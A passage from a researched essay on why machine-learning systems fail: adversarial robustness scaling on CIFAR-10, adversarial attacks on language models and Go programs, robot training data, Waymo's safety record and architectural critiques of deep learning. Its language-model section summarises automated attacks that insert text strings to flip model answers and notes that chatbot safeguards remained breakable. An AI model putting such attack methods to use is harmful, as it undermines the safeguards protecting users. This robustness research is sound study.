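Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, fitted a more detailed law:

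*L* = *A*/*N*<sup>α</sup> + *B*/*D*<sup>β</sup> + *E*

*N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the number of training images, and *E* is the loss that remains when both are unlimited. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training photographs, so the experiments added up to 100 million images from image generators, and *B* and *E* were allowed to depend on how realistic those images were. The law showed that the previous record holder was too large for its amount of training data. A network less than a third of its size scored about one point higher with the same training computation.

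The team's best network set the record of 73.71% after training on 300 million synthetic images, which took over 10<sup>21</sup> operations. The team estimated that reaching human performance with the same methods would take about 10<sup>30</sup> operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best chips then available.

Their law levels off near 90%, so even unlimited computation would not take the score to 100%. To find out why, three members of the team and GPT-4 examined the 2,629 altered photographs that the best network had got wrong. They judged that 727 no longer fitted their labels. In 39% of these, the attack had produced what looked like a different animal or vehicle, and most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the network. In the rest, no object was recognisable. Assuming that people would also get right the 7,371 photographs that the network got right, their average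 accuracy would be 90.46%, close to where the law levels off.

These spoiled images explain the plateau but not the gap between networks and people. Without them, the network's score rises to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%, which still leaves a gap of 17 points. The network then makes nearly six times as many errors as people do, up from just under three times as many. The human figures come from three raters who all worked on the project, so they need repeating with more people.

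The record has hardly moved since. In 2026, the highest leaderboard score against the best known attacks is still 73.71%. An add-on called MeanSparse appeared to raise the same network to 75.28%, until a tailored attack brought it down to 73.10%. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (Wang, 2026) reports 76.4% with a different add-on, compared with 74.1% for the original network in the same test. That test used only a quarter of the test photographs, and accuracy on unaltered ones fell from 93.7% to 91.9%. Wang's add-on also makes gradients misleading, which can hide weaknesses. Wang designed an attack to get around this, but others may find a stronger one. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories instead of ten, the RobustBench record is 42.66%.

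Scaling helps more when nobody searches for the worst alteration. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) tested 36 vision models on photographs altered with geometric masks, simulated weather and changes of artistic style. Models with ten times as many parameters failed 13 percentage points less often on average, and those with ten times as much training data failed 3 points less often. After alteration, the best model failed on 10.3% of the images it had originally classified correctly. The paper calls these alterations attacks, but they were the same for every model, so the failures are closer to failures on rare inputs. Larger models also tended to have more training data, so the two estimates partly measure the same thing.

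### Fragile clues, scarce data and a trade-off

Researchers have proposed several reasons why ordinary training leaves networks so exposed. Ilyas and colleagues argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that networks rely on faint patterns that people do not notice but that help predict the label. To test this, they altered photographs so that a network misread them, for example a dog as a cat, and then relabelled each photograph with the network's wrong answer. The new labels looked wrong to people, but a second network trained only on this dataset still classified unaltered photographs far better than chance. The faint patterns added to the dog photographs must therefore also occur in real photographs of cats.

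*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras et al., 2019) showed why giving up such patterns can make a classifier less accurate on ordinary pictures. Suppose a picture contains one sturdy clue, such as the shape of the ears, that points to the right animal 95% of the time, and 1,000 faint clues that each lean towards the right answer by a tenth of their random variation. A classifier that adds up the faint clues is right 99.9% of the time, but an attacker who shifts each clue by a fifth of its variation reverses them all, cutting the classifier's accuracy to 0.1%. A classifier that uses only the sturdy clue stays at 95% under attack, but makes about 60 times as many errors on ordinary pictures as the one that uses the faint clues.

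Robust networks are indeed less accurate on unaltered photographs. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the ten most robust CIFAR-10 networks with the best ordinary one. The robust networks averaged 93.65% accuracy and the ordinary one scored 99.50%, so the robust networks made about thirteen times as many errors. The gap was 13 points on ImageNet and 21 points on CIFAR-100. Part of the gap arises because the best ordinary networks also have better designs. All 98 robust CIFAR-10 networks together averaged 12.0 points below the best ordinary network, but 7.6 points below ordinary networks of the same or a similar design.

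The trade-off between robust and ordinary accuracy is not rigid, though, because both have risen since 2018, robust accuracy by 30 points and ordinary accuracy by 6.5. Much of the early loss in ordinary accuracy evidently came from poor training, and nobody knows how much of the remaining loss is unavoidable.

A shortage of data may explain why better training helped. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018), Schmidt and colleagues analysed a simple problem with two overlapping clouds of points. One example can be enough to learn an accurate classifier, but the number needed for a robust one grows roughly with the square root of the number of input values. The gains from synthetic images fit this explanation. But the scaling law of Bartoldson and colleagues predicts a shortfall at any realistic amount of computing, even with unlimited perfect images, so a shortage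 of images cannot be the only obstacle.

### Regions that fill the space of images

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, offer a geometric explanation. They consider the set of all inputs that a network labels "cat" with more than 90% confidence. To sample from this region, they start with random noise and adjust it until the network's confidence passes 90%. They then estimate how many dimensions the region spans, using a measure called the participation ratio:

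*d* = (Σ λ<sub>*i*</sub>)<sup>2</sup> / Σ λ<sub>*i*</sub><sup>2</sup>

Here λ<sub>*i*</sub> is how much the samples vary in the *i*-th independent direction. If they vary equally in ten directions and not at all in the rest, *d* is 10.

The participation ratio is about 10 for natural photographs of one kind of object and about 3,060, out of a possible 3,072, for an ordinary network's region. A second method, based on the distances between neighbouring samples, gives about 20 for the photographs and at least 500 for the network's region. Many inputs that a network confidently classifies as cats look like television static to a person.

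The more dimensions the region has, the closer it tends to come to other images. A wire stretched across a room is probably some way from a person standing there, a large sheet is probably closer, and foam that fills the room touches them. Similarly, a "cat" region that extends in nearly every direction passes close to almost every photograph of a dog, so a small change to the photograph is enough to move it into the region.

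Salvatore and colleagues calculated the distance for a simple case where the region is an ellipsoid. The expected squared distance from a random point is about (*D* − *d*)/6, plus a term that depends on the ellipsoid's size, where *D* is the dimension of the whole space and *d* is the dimension of the region. With *D* = 3,072, the squared distance falls from about 500 for a region with few dimensions to about 50 for one that spans them all. Even 50 is too far to explain the attacks, since a change of 8/255 in every number has a squared length of only 3. In real networks without defences, however, the measured distance was close to zero.

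The theory predicts that more robust networks have "cat" regions with fewer dimensions, and that random images are farther from those regions. Salvatore and colleagues tested 18 networks, with robust accuracies from 0% to over 70%, and found both patterns. Even the most robust network had regions with a participation ratio of about 250, about 25 times that of natural photographs. Nearly all samples from individual regions were still noise. The exceptions came from robust networks' smallest regions, such as a "deer" region with a participation ratio of 80, where some samples looked like deer.

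A correlation across 18 networks does not show that the number of dimensions causes the weakness. Adversarial training might shrink the regions and improve robustness separately. Training a network specifically to have smaller regions, which none of these had been, and then measuring its robust accuracy would be a direct test. The comparison with people is also uneven. Salvatore and colleagues measured everything the network accepts as a cat, but for people they measured only photographs of cats. People also recognise cats in cartoons, sketches and grainy pictures, so the human region must be larger than the photographs suggest.

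Robust networks may also draw category boundaries in different places than people do. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to produce 1,008 pictures on which two robust networks confidently disagreed, then asked 60 people to choose between the two answers. Each of the four networks matched people's choices about half the time (48.6% to 51.3%), while the majority choice of the other participants matched people's choices 85.0% to 86.8% of the time.

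The average has to be 50% because whenever two networks give opposite answers, exactly one of them agrees with the person. The result shows only that none of the four networks agreed with people clearly more often than the others. A fairer comparison uses 17 other robust networks that played no part in making the pictures. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Adversarial training therefore seems to make a network's answers stable near its training images without making its categories much like ours.

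### Whether larger language models resist attack

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) is the first large public study of how a language model's size affects its robustness. It covers two families of open models (7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters and 0.5 billion to 14 billion), tested mostly on yes-or-no tasks such as deciding whether an email is spam. An automated search looked for a short string of text that changed the model's answer when added to the input.

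Without any defence, larger models were harder to attack on some tasks but not on others. When the models judged whether film reviews were positive, the attack succeeded nearly every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 124 million, and on a task comparing the lengths of two words, size made no difference. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) found a similar lack of pattern in models that score the quality of answers, with the 3-billion-parameter version generally more robust than those with 1 billion or 8 billion.

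Adversarial training helped models of every size. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack's success rate from over 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it under 5%. Larger models needed fewer training examples to reach a given level of robustness, but more computation overall because each example takes more to process. They were also more robust to slight changes in the attack. After training against text added at the end of the input, they could mostly resist text inserted shortly before the end. No model reliably resisted text added at the beginning. Jia and Liang had found much the same with their distracting sentences eight years earlier.

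For each model, Howe and colleagues then plotted the computation an attacker needs for a 2% success rate against the computation the developer has used for adversarial training, with both axes logarithmic. Every line had a slope below 1. If the slope were 0.5, for example, a developer who used four times as much computation would force the attacker to use only twice as much. The attacker therefore gains whenever both sides double their computation.

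The lines for larger models were higher, so the attacker's advantage shrank with size. If this trend continued, attacking a large enough model would take more computation than defending it. In *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, Canale (2026) reanalysed the data and found that the training computation needed to hold the attack success rate below 10% grows as the number of parameters to the power 0.60, with a 95% interval of 0.42 to 0.78. A model ten times larger would need about four times as much adversarial training, a smaller share of its total training computation.

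This is the most hopeful evidence that scaling might help with the worst case, but relying on it requires a long extrapolation. The models are small by current standards, most of the tasks are simple, and the calculation holds the strength of the attack fixed, whereas real attackers also get more computation. In 2025, the safeguards on the best chatbots were still vulnerable despite their developers' concerted efforts.

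### Superhuman Go programs and the opponents that beat them

The rules of Go decide who has won, so an attack on a Go program cannot succeed by changing the right answer, whereas people can argue about whether an altered image still deserves its label. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent purely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. The opponent won over 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, even though it plays Go poorly and human amateurs can beat it.

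Its most effective attack was to let KataGo build a ring of stones around a small group and then surround the ring. KataGo treated the ring as safe until it was too late to save. Human experts learned the attack and, without a computer's help, used it to beat KataGo and other superhuman programs.

A gap in the training data can explain the first defeat. KataGo learns by playing against itself, and nothing in that process favoured this strategy, so its millions of games would have contained few such positions. The failure of the repairs is harder to explain this way. Tseng and colleagues tested a version of KataGo trained on hand-built ring positions, another that had undergone repeated adversarial training, and a third program with a different kind of network. Some of these resisted the original attack, but newly trained opponents beat all three, mostly with new forms of the ring attack.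 The programs had apparently learned to recognise particular rings rather than the general rule for whether a ring can survive, which people pick up quickly.

### Is the worst case a fair standard?

People fail worst-case tests too. Bartoldson and colleagues cite experiments in which people misread altered images, some after only a brief look and others with unlimited time. Their estimate of about 90% for people is probably too high, because the attack targeted a network, not the human raters. Nobody can compute the gradient of a person's brain, so we don't know how badly an attacker could fool human vision.

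So 100% robust accuracy would be an unfair target, but that does little to explain the failures of present systems. An ordinary network scores 0% on photographs altered to cause errors, even though the photographs look unchanged to people, and superhuman Go programs lose to a strategy that an amateur can counter.

A better objection is that robust accuracy treats a photograph with one harmful version in 10<sup>3,780</sup> in the same way as a photograph with billions. If nobody is attacking, it matters much more how common the harmful versions are. Probabilistic robustness measures this. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, define it for an input *x* with correct label *y* as the chance that the model *f* is still right after a random alteration δ within the limit:

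PR(*x*) = *P*[*f*(*x* + δ) = *y*]

If one in a million random alterations to a photograph causes an error, PR is 0.999999, but the photograph still counts as a failure in robust accuracy. PR lies between average accuracy, which is measured without alterations, and robust accuracy, which depends only on the most harmful one. Its weakness is that someone has to choose how the random alterations are distributed. Faint pixel noise is easy to simulate, but results from it are weak evidence of how a model will handle fog or a dirty lens.

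Zhang and colleagues compared 13 training methods on 229 models. In most cases, adversarial training improved both accuracy under deliberate attack (robust accuracy) and robustness to random alterations (probabilistic robustness), and did so better than methods designed for probabilistic robustness. Those methods kept more of the accuracy on unaltered images but protected less against deliberate attacks.

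The right measure depends on who chooses the input. A PR of 0.999999 might be enough for a factory camera that has to cope with sensor noise. A spammer can keep trying and needs only one message to get through, so the relevant measure is pass@k. If a spam filter had the same PR, a spammer who tried a million random alterations would have a 63% chance of getting at least one past it, and one who could compute the filter's gradients might need only a few tries.

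## Scarcity of physical-world data in robots and driverless cars

Robots and driverless cars fail at tasks that nobody designed to be hard, such as picking up a full glass or driving past roadworks. A popular explanation is that they have too little training data. Language models could train on text that people had already put online, but nobody had kept a record of how hard a hand squeezes a wet glass or how a sleeve moves when someone tugs it. Such actions have to be recorded in real time, which makes the data slow to collect.

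In the 1980s, before deep learning, the roboticist Hans Moravec noticed that engineers could get a computer to play draughts like an adult but not to see and move like a one-year-old. This observation, known as Moravec's paradox, still seems to hold, since even the best chatbots make visual mistakes on easy questions. Moravec's explanation was that our ancestors have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years but reasoning abstractly for far less time. If that is the main reason, physical tasks might stay hard even with plenty of data.

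### How much data robots have

*Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics* (Goldberg, 2025) measures training data by how long a person would take to read or watch it. The text and images used to train a large model come to about 100,000 years, while the largest robot dataset reported at the time came to about one year.

Goldberg does not show the arithmetic behind the total, but a calculation from Llama 3's training text gives a similar figure. At three quarters of a word per token, 15 trillion tokens are about 11 trillion words. A person reading 250 words a minute, day and night, would read 131 million words a year and take about 86,000 years to finish.

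The one-year figure counts only recordings that pair video with the commands sent to a robot's motors. Companies usually make these by teleoperation, in which a person repeatedly steers the robot by remote control through a task such as folding a towel. Some companies now record people instead. Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* reported 270,000 hours of data in November 2025, and its *GEN-1* reported over 500,000 hours in April 2026, mostly from devices that people wear on their hands while they work. Figure, a Californian maker of humanoid robots, has a dataset of human activity called Index. Fox's *A new AI model for general-purpose humanoid robots* (2026) reports that more than 90,000 people contribute to Index each week and that it grows by about 35 minutes every second. Driving data is also plentiful, since Waymo had covered 271.3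 million miles without a human driver by June 2026.

| Data | Reported size | Years of continuous reading, watching or doing |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3's training text | 15 trillion tokens | about 86,000 |
| All of YouTube, by Goldberg's estimate | – | 35,000 |
| Largest robot dataset, by Goldberg's estimate | – | about 1 |
| Generalist, November 2025 | 270,000 hours | 31 |
| Generalist, April 2026 | 500,000 hours | 57 |
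| Waymo's driverless miles | 271.3 million miles | about 1,550, at 20 miles an hour |
| Figure's Index | 35 minutes per second | 2,100 more each year |

At Index's current rate, collecting 100,000 years of recordings would take 48 years, compared with Goldberg's estimate of 100,000 years for robot recordings at the 2025 rate.

However, the number of years of data is a poor measure of what a model can learn from it. Ambi Robotics, a company that Goldberg co-founded, has 22 years of recordings from machines that sort parcels. They cover over 100 million parcels at about seven seconds each, and most of them must look alike. Generalist found that the quality and variety of its data mattered more than the volume, as Fang and colleagues had found for web images. Nobody knows how many years of varied physical data a general-purpose robot needs, and it could be far fewer than 100,000.

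### Results on familiar tasks

Generalist reports that the error of robot models falls as a power law with more training data, as it does for language models. The more recorded movements a model learns from in the first stage of training (pretraining), the smaller its error in predicting the next movement on a particular job, such as hanging up clothes, after further training on that job. Models with one billion parameters soon stopped improving as data was added, while those with six or seven billion kept improving.

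Success rates on tasks have also risen, which accurate movement prediction alone does not guarantee. All three systems in the table had further training on the task itself, and GEN-1 used about an hour of robot data per task.

| Task | No pretraining | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuum cleaners | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |

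These are the company's own results on tasks it chose, and it acknowledges that other tasks do not reach 99%. Still, at least for run-to-run failures, they are evidence against the claim that worst-case reliability does not improve. In one demonstration, a robot packed blocks 1,800 times in a row without anyone stepping in. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of failure, only about one in 70 million sets of 1,800 attempts would have no failures, so the failure rate on that task must be well below 1%.

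More data can explain only part of the improvement from GEN-0 to GEN-1. The average failure rate fell from 36% to 1% while the dataset roughly doubled. Even at the steepest exponent Hestness and colleagues measured for images, doubling the data would cut errors by only about 30%. Generalist also added reinforcement learning, human guidance and new ways of running the model, and these changes probably produced most of the improvement.

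### Results in unfamiliar homes

A household robot has to cope with furniture it has never seen, whereas a factory can keep every box in the same place. Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025) tested robots in homes that were absent from the training data, and varied the number of locations where that data was collected. With about 100 training locations, the robots did nearly as well in the new homes as a model that had also trained in those homes.

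They also removed one source of training data at a time. Without pictures and text from the web, success at moving unfamiliar objects into a drawer fell from 94% to 74%, but success at cleaning tasks hardly changed (83% to 82%). Without recordings from stationary robots in many other homes, success fell to 31% at moving the objects and 57% at cleaning. Web data therefore helped the robot recognise new objects but did little to replace physical experience.

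The scores give credit for each part of a task. A robot with an 83% chance of putting away each of ten dishes would put away all ten only 16% of the time.

Figure used a stricter standard for Helix 2.5, the model it released in September 2026, counting a trial as a success only if the robot finished the whole task. The robots tidied living rooms, made beds and folded towels in 30 unfamiliar homes. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that they succeeded in 56% of trials, compared with 9% (8% according to Fox) for a model that had the same task training but no pretraining on Index. Figure had trained the robots on all three tasks elsewhere, so only the homes and objects were new.

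All-or-nothing scoring makes the improvement look larger than it would on a single movement. In 腾讯科技's Chinese report *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, a room counts as tidied only if the robot puts away all 13 to 15 toys with no human intervention for safety. If the overall rates applied to a room with 14 toys, the chance of success with each toy would have risen from 84% to 96%. At 96%, the robot would still need help with one toy in 25, which would make it a nuisance to own.

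Unfamiliar surroundings may no longer be the main cause of failure. 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026) reports that Helix 2.5, using half as much task data, did as well in homes where it had not been trained as its predecessor did at the single site where that model had been trained. If training on site gives a robot no advantage, most of the remaining failures must have another cause, such as clumsy hands. But the comparison is between two different models, so Helix 2.5 might do better if Figure trained it in the test homes.

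Skills learned on one robot can also transfer to another. Physical Intelligence's later model, π0.7, folded clothes with two industrial arms after learning to fold only on much smaller ones, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Physical Intelligence* (2026). Such transfer could ease the data shortage by letting recordings from one robot train another.

### Language models that control robots

Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) ranks robot-control systems on many benchmarks. In November 2026, the top two were general language models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, which control a robot by writing code. This is the hardest fact to explain if robots are held back only by a lack of robot recordings, because models known mainly for text and code should not then beat systems designed for robots.

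Progress has also been abrupt. On five benchmarks, the share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80% of the time rose from 17% to 25% in the year to August 2026, then to 43% in the next three months. There was no measurable progress on precision tasks during that year, but afterwards the leading system's odds of outscoring a rival rose 21-fold.

Playground suspects that the labs are training these models specifically to use robots. Across 21 language models, skill at coding largely predicts skill at controlling robots, with a rank correlation of 0.81. But Astra scores 382 points above that trend, which makes its odds of outscoring a rival about nine times what the trend predicts. Extra robot training would explain the difference and keep the data explanation plausible, but Playground's public results can't show whether it happened. Writing code also lets a model leave fine motor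 control to conventional software, which needs no training data.

The best language model still fully completes only one in ten of the hardest tasks on a benchmark that uses real robots. Each attempt takes about three minutes and costs about $12 in computation, so each completed task takes about 30 minutes and costs about $115, most of which is spent on failed attempts. Playground calculates that the model would complete nine in ten within a year if the recent pace of improvement held, but that pace was measured over only three months, and two releases eight days apart account for much of the gain.

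### How many miles it takes to show that a car is safe

Driving is a good test of the explanation because data has become plentiful there. It also shows how much data people need to verify reliability, quite apart from how much a car needs to learn. In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, asked how far driverless cars would have to go to show that they were as safe as people. Human drivers in the United States were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* describes the method, which treats each mile as a separate trial with the same small chance *r* of a death. The chance of driving *n* miles without one is (1 − *r*)<sup>*n*</sup>. To be 95% confident that the car is at least as safe as people, this chance must be no more than 5% for a car with the human rate:

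(1 − *r*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05

*n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *r*) ≈ 3.00 / (1.09 × 10<sup>−8</sup>) ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need twelve and a half years to cover about 274 million miles. GlobalSpec quotes Paddock as saying that no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million autonomous miles at the time.

Even a car twice as safe as human drivers would probably fail the test, since it would have a 78% chance of at least one death in 275 million miles, and would then need to drive further. Showing a modest improvement takes even more driving. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) cites the RAND Corporation, where Kalra and Paddock did their work, for a figure of five billion miles to demonstrate a 20% reduction. Over that distance, we would expect about 55 deaths at the human rate and 44 at the improved rate, but the count could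 easily vary by seven either way, so the difference is hard to distinguish from chance. The paper objects that the normal distribution behind such estimates is inaccurate when crashes are few, and proposes an epidemiological method instead.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not prove cars safe before they went on sale. Companies can partly avoid this problem by counting injuries, which are much more common than deaths. Waymo uses a rate of 3.77 injury crashes per million miles for human drivers, and at that rate the same calculation gives about 800,000 miles.

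### Waymo's record

By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven almost 275 million miles, the distance in Kalra and Paddock's example. They had been in about 183 crashes with injuries, 82% fewer than the roughly 1,024 expected of human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. They had been in about 3 crashes with serious injuries or deaths, 95% fewer than the 58 expected. The distance alone does not establish how Waymo's death rate compares with that of human drivers, because the calculation requires that there be no deaths and that the car stay the same, and Waymo keeps changing its software and routes.

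Waymo did the analysis itself. It raises the figures for human drivers to account for the 32% of injury crashes that people never report to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction would still be about 74%. The figure for serious injuries has no such adjustment.

Independent support also comes from IIHS, a research institute that US insurers fund. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes of the kind people usually report to the police than human drivers did. The study used about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024, and Waymo did worse than people in only one of the four cities, Austin, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). Waymo's own figures to June 2026 show 84% fewer injury crashes in Austin, but they cover different years and count only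 crashes with injuries.

Waymo's cars had a good average record but still had trouble with unusual road conditions. On November 11, 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from freeways. *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (Technopolis News, 2026) reports that three Waymo cars had driven into an active construction closure on Route 101, and that a separate incident on another freeway involved highway patrol vehicles. The department had already restricted Waymo after similar incidents in May, but the problem recurred despite Waymo's corrections. The department found "an imminent hazard to public safety", according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Waymo then paused freeway rides across the country but kept its cars running on city streets.

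This does not contradict the 82% figure, because Waymo's human benchmark leaves out freeways. It does show that a fleet can have a low crash rate and still fail on rare inputs. Closures make up a small share of miles, and a car can enter one without hitting anything, so these mistakes may never appear in the crash statistics. They are also likely to repeat, because cars in one fleet share software. If one car wrongly enters a closure, the next may well do the same, as seems to have happened on Route 101.

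### What maps, sensors and service areas contribute

Waymo's record shows that a machine can drive reliably, but it is weaker evidence that scaling produced that reliability. Besides cameras, its cars use radar, lidar and detailed maps that the company makes in advance. Lidar measures distances by bouncing laser light off objects, which removes some errors in judging how far away they are. The maps show where the lanes and traffic lights should be, even when a lorry blocks the car's view.

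The company also limits what the cars encounter by operating them only in chosen areas. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that before the pause, the cars used freeways in only five of thirteen areas. In the earlier example of a million kinds of traffic situation, keeping a car out of snow and off mountain roads removes part of the long tail without any extra training examples. When a car meets something unfamiliar within its area, a human operator can log in and guide it.

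Goldberg attributes Waymo's success to combining learned models with what he calls good old-fashioned engineering. Engineers divide driving into parts, such as tracking objects and planning a path, so they can test and repair each one separately. Goldberg's evidence is partly second-hand, and he has an interest in the approach's success because his company, Ambi Robotics, relies on it too. But Waymo's own *ChauffeurNet* also found that imitating human drivers was not enough.

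How much each measure contributes is unknown. Finding out would require a comparison with a fleet that drove similar roads using only cameras, without detailed maps or remote help. The freeway incidents suggest a limit to maps, since a construction closure means the road no longer matches the map. The car then depends more on what it can see and has learned, so weaknesses in the learned part would probably show there.

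### Scarce data or poor coverage?

Scarcity of physical data is mostly a special case of poor coverage. The coverage is poor partly because someone has to pay to record touch and movement, whereas people produced text in the course of their lives. Scarcity would be a separate explanation if robots needed data that no amount of human activity could supply, such as recordings of their own motor commands.

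Goldberg argued in 2025 that robots did need robot data, and that ordinary video was no substitute because software cannot recover precise finger movements from two-dimensional images. Later results have weakened that argument. Index, a record of human behaviour, raised Figure's success rate from 9% to 56%, and GEN-1's pretraining used no robot data. Figure's *Project Go-Big* reports that robots learned to navigate cluttered homes purely from first-person video filmed by people. But navigation needs little precision, and both Helix 2.5 and GEN-1 still needed some task-specific training, so human recordings have reduced but not eliminated the need for robot data.

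Computers can simulate almost unlimited robot data, complete with motor commands, so simulation should have solved the problem if robots lacked only quantity of data. It works well for flying and walking, as Goldberg notes, but much less well for handling objects, where an error of less than a millimetre can decide whether a robot carries a glass or drops it. OpenAI's Rubik's Cube hand, which trained entirely in simulation, failed on most of the hardest scrambles. Data for handling objects must therefore be physically accurate as well as plentiful.

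Researchers could separate the two problems by training the same robot on more and more simulated examples and testing it both in the simulator and on real objects. If success rose in the simulator but levelled off in reality, the simulator's inaccurate physics would be the cause. If it levelled off in both, the robot would need a better model or better hands. Construction closures would be an even better test, because the physics of driving past traffic cones is simple and a simulator can vary their layout endlessly. If a car practised on thousands of different simulated closures and still drove into real ones, the cause would be something other than a shortage of examples.

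## Whether a missing architectural feature explains the limits

Several prominent critics of deep learning argued that a network that keeps failing however many examples it sees may lack a part it needs. They blamed the architecture, the design chosen before training that determines which calculations a network performs and how its layers connect. If they were right, the limits should have persisted under scaling until someone added the missing part.

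### What the critics thought was missing

In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2016) argued that machines should have causal models of the world, intuitive theories of physics and psychology, and compositionality, the ability to build new ideas out of familiar parts. Without these, they argued, networks need far more experience than people. One of their examples was a DeepMind network that played each Atari game for about 924 hours. A professional player scored over ten times as much at Frostbite after two hours of practice. The later system in *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* was a success for the architectural view because it learned a model of each game, planned with it, and also needed only two hours of play.

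Marcus (2018) argued in *Deep Learning* that the missing part was a way to handle variables, like the *x* in algebra. The evidence included a 1997 experiment that trained small networks to copy binary numbers but showed them only even ones. The networks copied some new even numbers correctly but turned 15 into 14. Even numbers in binary always end in 0, so training had never required the output for the last digit to switch on. Marcus concluded that networks can fill the gaps between their training examples but cannot go beyond them. The training examples did not rule out this error, though, because "copy everything but the last digit, and write 0 there" fits them just as well as "copy everything".

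Marcus listed ten limits of networks: they need a lot of data, transfer poorly to new situations, have no natural way to handle hierarchical structure, are weak at open-ended inference, are opaque, make little use of prior knowledge, don't distinguish cause from correlation, depend on a stable world, give answers that nobody can fully trust, and are difficult to engineer. He proposed combining them with symbol manipulation, the rule-based methods of older AI.

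One of Marcus's claims soon failed. He wrote that deep learning had no mechanism for learning from a verbal definition, such as that a "schmister" is a sister aged between 10 and 21. In 2020, Brown and colleagues gave GPT-3 the definitions of invented words, and it used the words sensibly in sentences. GPT-3 is a transformer, a type of network that Google researchers introduced in 2017, before Marcus's paper came out, so the ability came from scaling and not from a new architectural feature.

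Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given its prior knowledge and amount of practice. A chess program trained on millions of games has a lot of skill but may have little intelligence in this sense. Chollet thought deep learning lacked a way to put together a new program for an unfamiliar task, and designed the ARC puzzles to show this.

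Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) that machines need a world model, which predicts the effects of an action so that the machine can compare plans before it acts. In talks, LeCun also argued that models that write one token at a time are bound to be unreliable. If each token has an independent chance *e* of taking an answer off course for good, an answer of *n* tokens stays correct with probability

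*P* = (1 − *e*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If each token has a 1% chance (*e*) of making the answer permanently wrong, a 100-token answer is correct 37% of the time and a 1,000-token answer almost never. The assumption that errors are permanent is weak, because models that reason before answering write thousands of tokens and often notice a mistake and go back. On the tasks that OpenAI's staff delegated to agents, success also fell more slowly with length than this calculation implies.

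### Combining familiar words

The cleanest test of compositionality is Lake and Baroni's SCAN, which has 20,910 commands in a tiny artificial language. A network must translate each command into a list of actions. "Jump left" becomes a left turn and a jump, "jump twice" becomes two jumps, and "walk after run" becomes a run and then a walk. Words like "twice" work the same way with every verb, so a person who learns a new verb can follow any command that contains it.

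Lake and Baroni tested recurrent networks, an older design that reads one word at a time. The table compares the best of these with two later results from transformers.

| Test commands | Recurrent networks, 2018 | Language model with new prompts, 2022 | Transformer with new training, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 99.8% | at least 99% | – |
| "Jump" in combinations, after training on "jump" alone | 1.2% | at least 99% | at least 99.78% |
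| Longer action lists than in training | 20.8% | at least 99% | 0% |

As *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics* (2019) points out, the networks failed on "jump" because they had memorised a pattern that really was in the training data, where "jump" always meant exactly one jump. The paper's new architecture, which processes grammar and word meanings separately, did much better. The convolutional networks in *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) also did better, but their errors followed no pattern, so they had not fully learned any of the rules. These results made a new architecture look like a promising answer in 2019.

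Lake and Baroni later solved the "jump" problem with a standard transformer. In *Human-like Systematic Generalization through a Meta-learning Neural Network* (2023), they trained it on a long series of small exercises and shuffled the word meanings between exercises. "Jump" might mean walking in one exercise and looking in the next, so the network had to work out the meaning from the examples in its input instead of memorising it. The same transformer with ordinary training made at least seven times as many errors. Even with the new training, the network failed every time on longer action lists.

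*Least-to-Most Prompting* solved the length problem without changing the model's parameters. OpenAI's code-davinci-002 got 16% of the commands right with standard prompts that ask for step-by-step reasoning, and at least 99% with prompts that had it break each command into parts first.

*How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (2026) calls remedies like these auxiliary, because the network's design does not guarantee that it will apply a rule consistently. This is a fair concern about reliability, since a habit learned in training can lapse on some inputs. But people aren't guaranteed to apply rules consistently either. When Lake and Baroni gave 25 people a similar task with invented words, 80.7% of their answers followed the rules, compared with 82.4% of the network's.

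### What a transformer cannot compute in one pass

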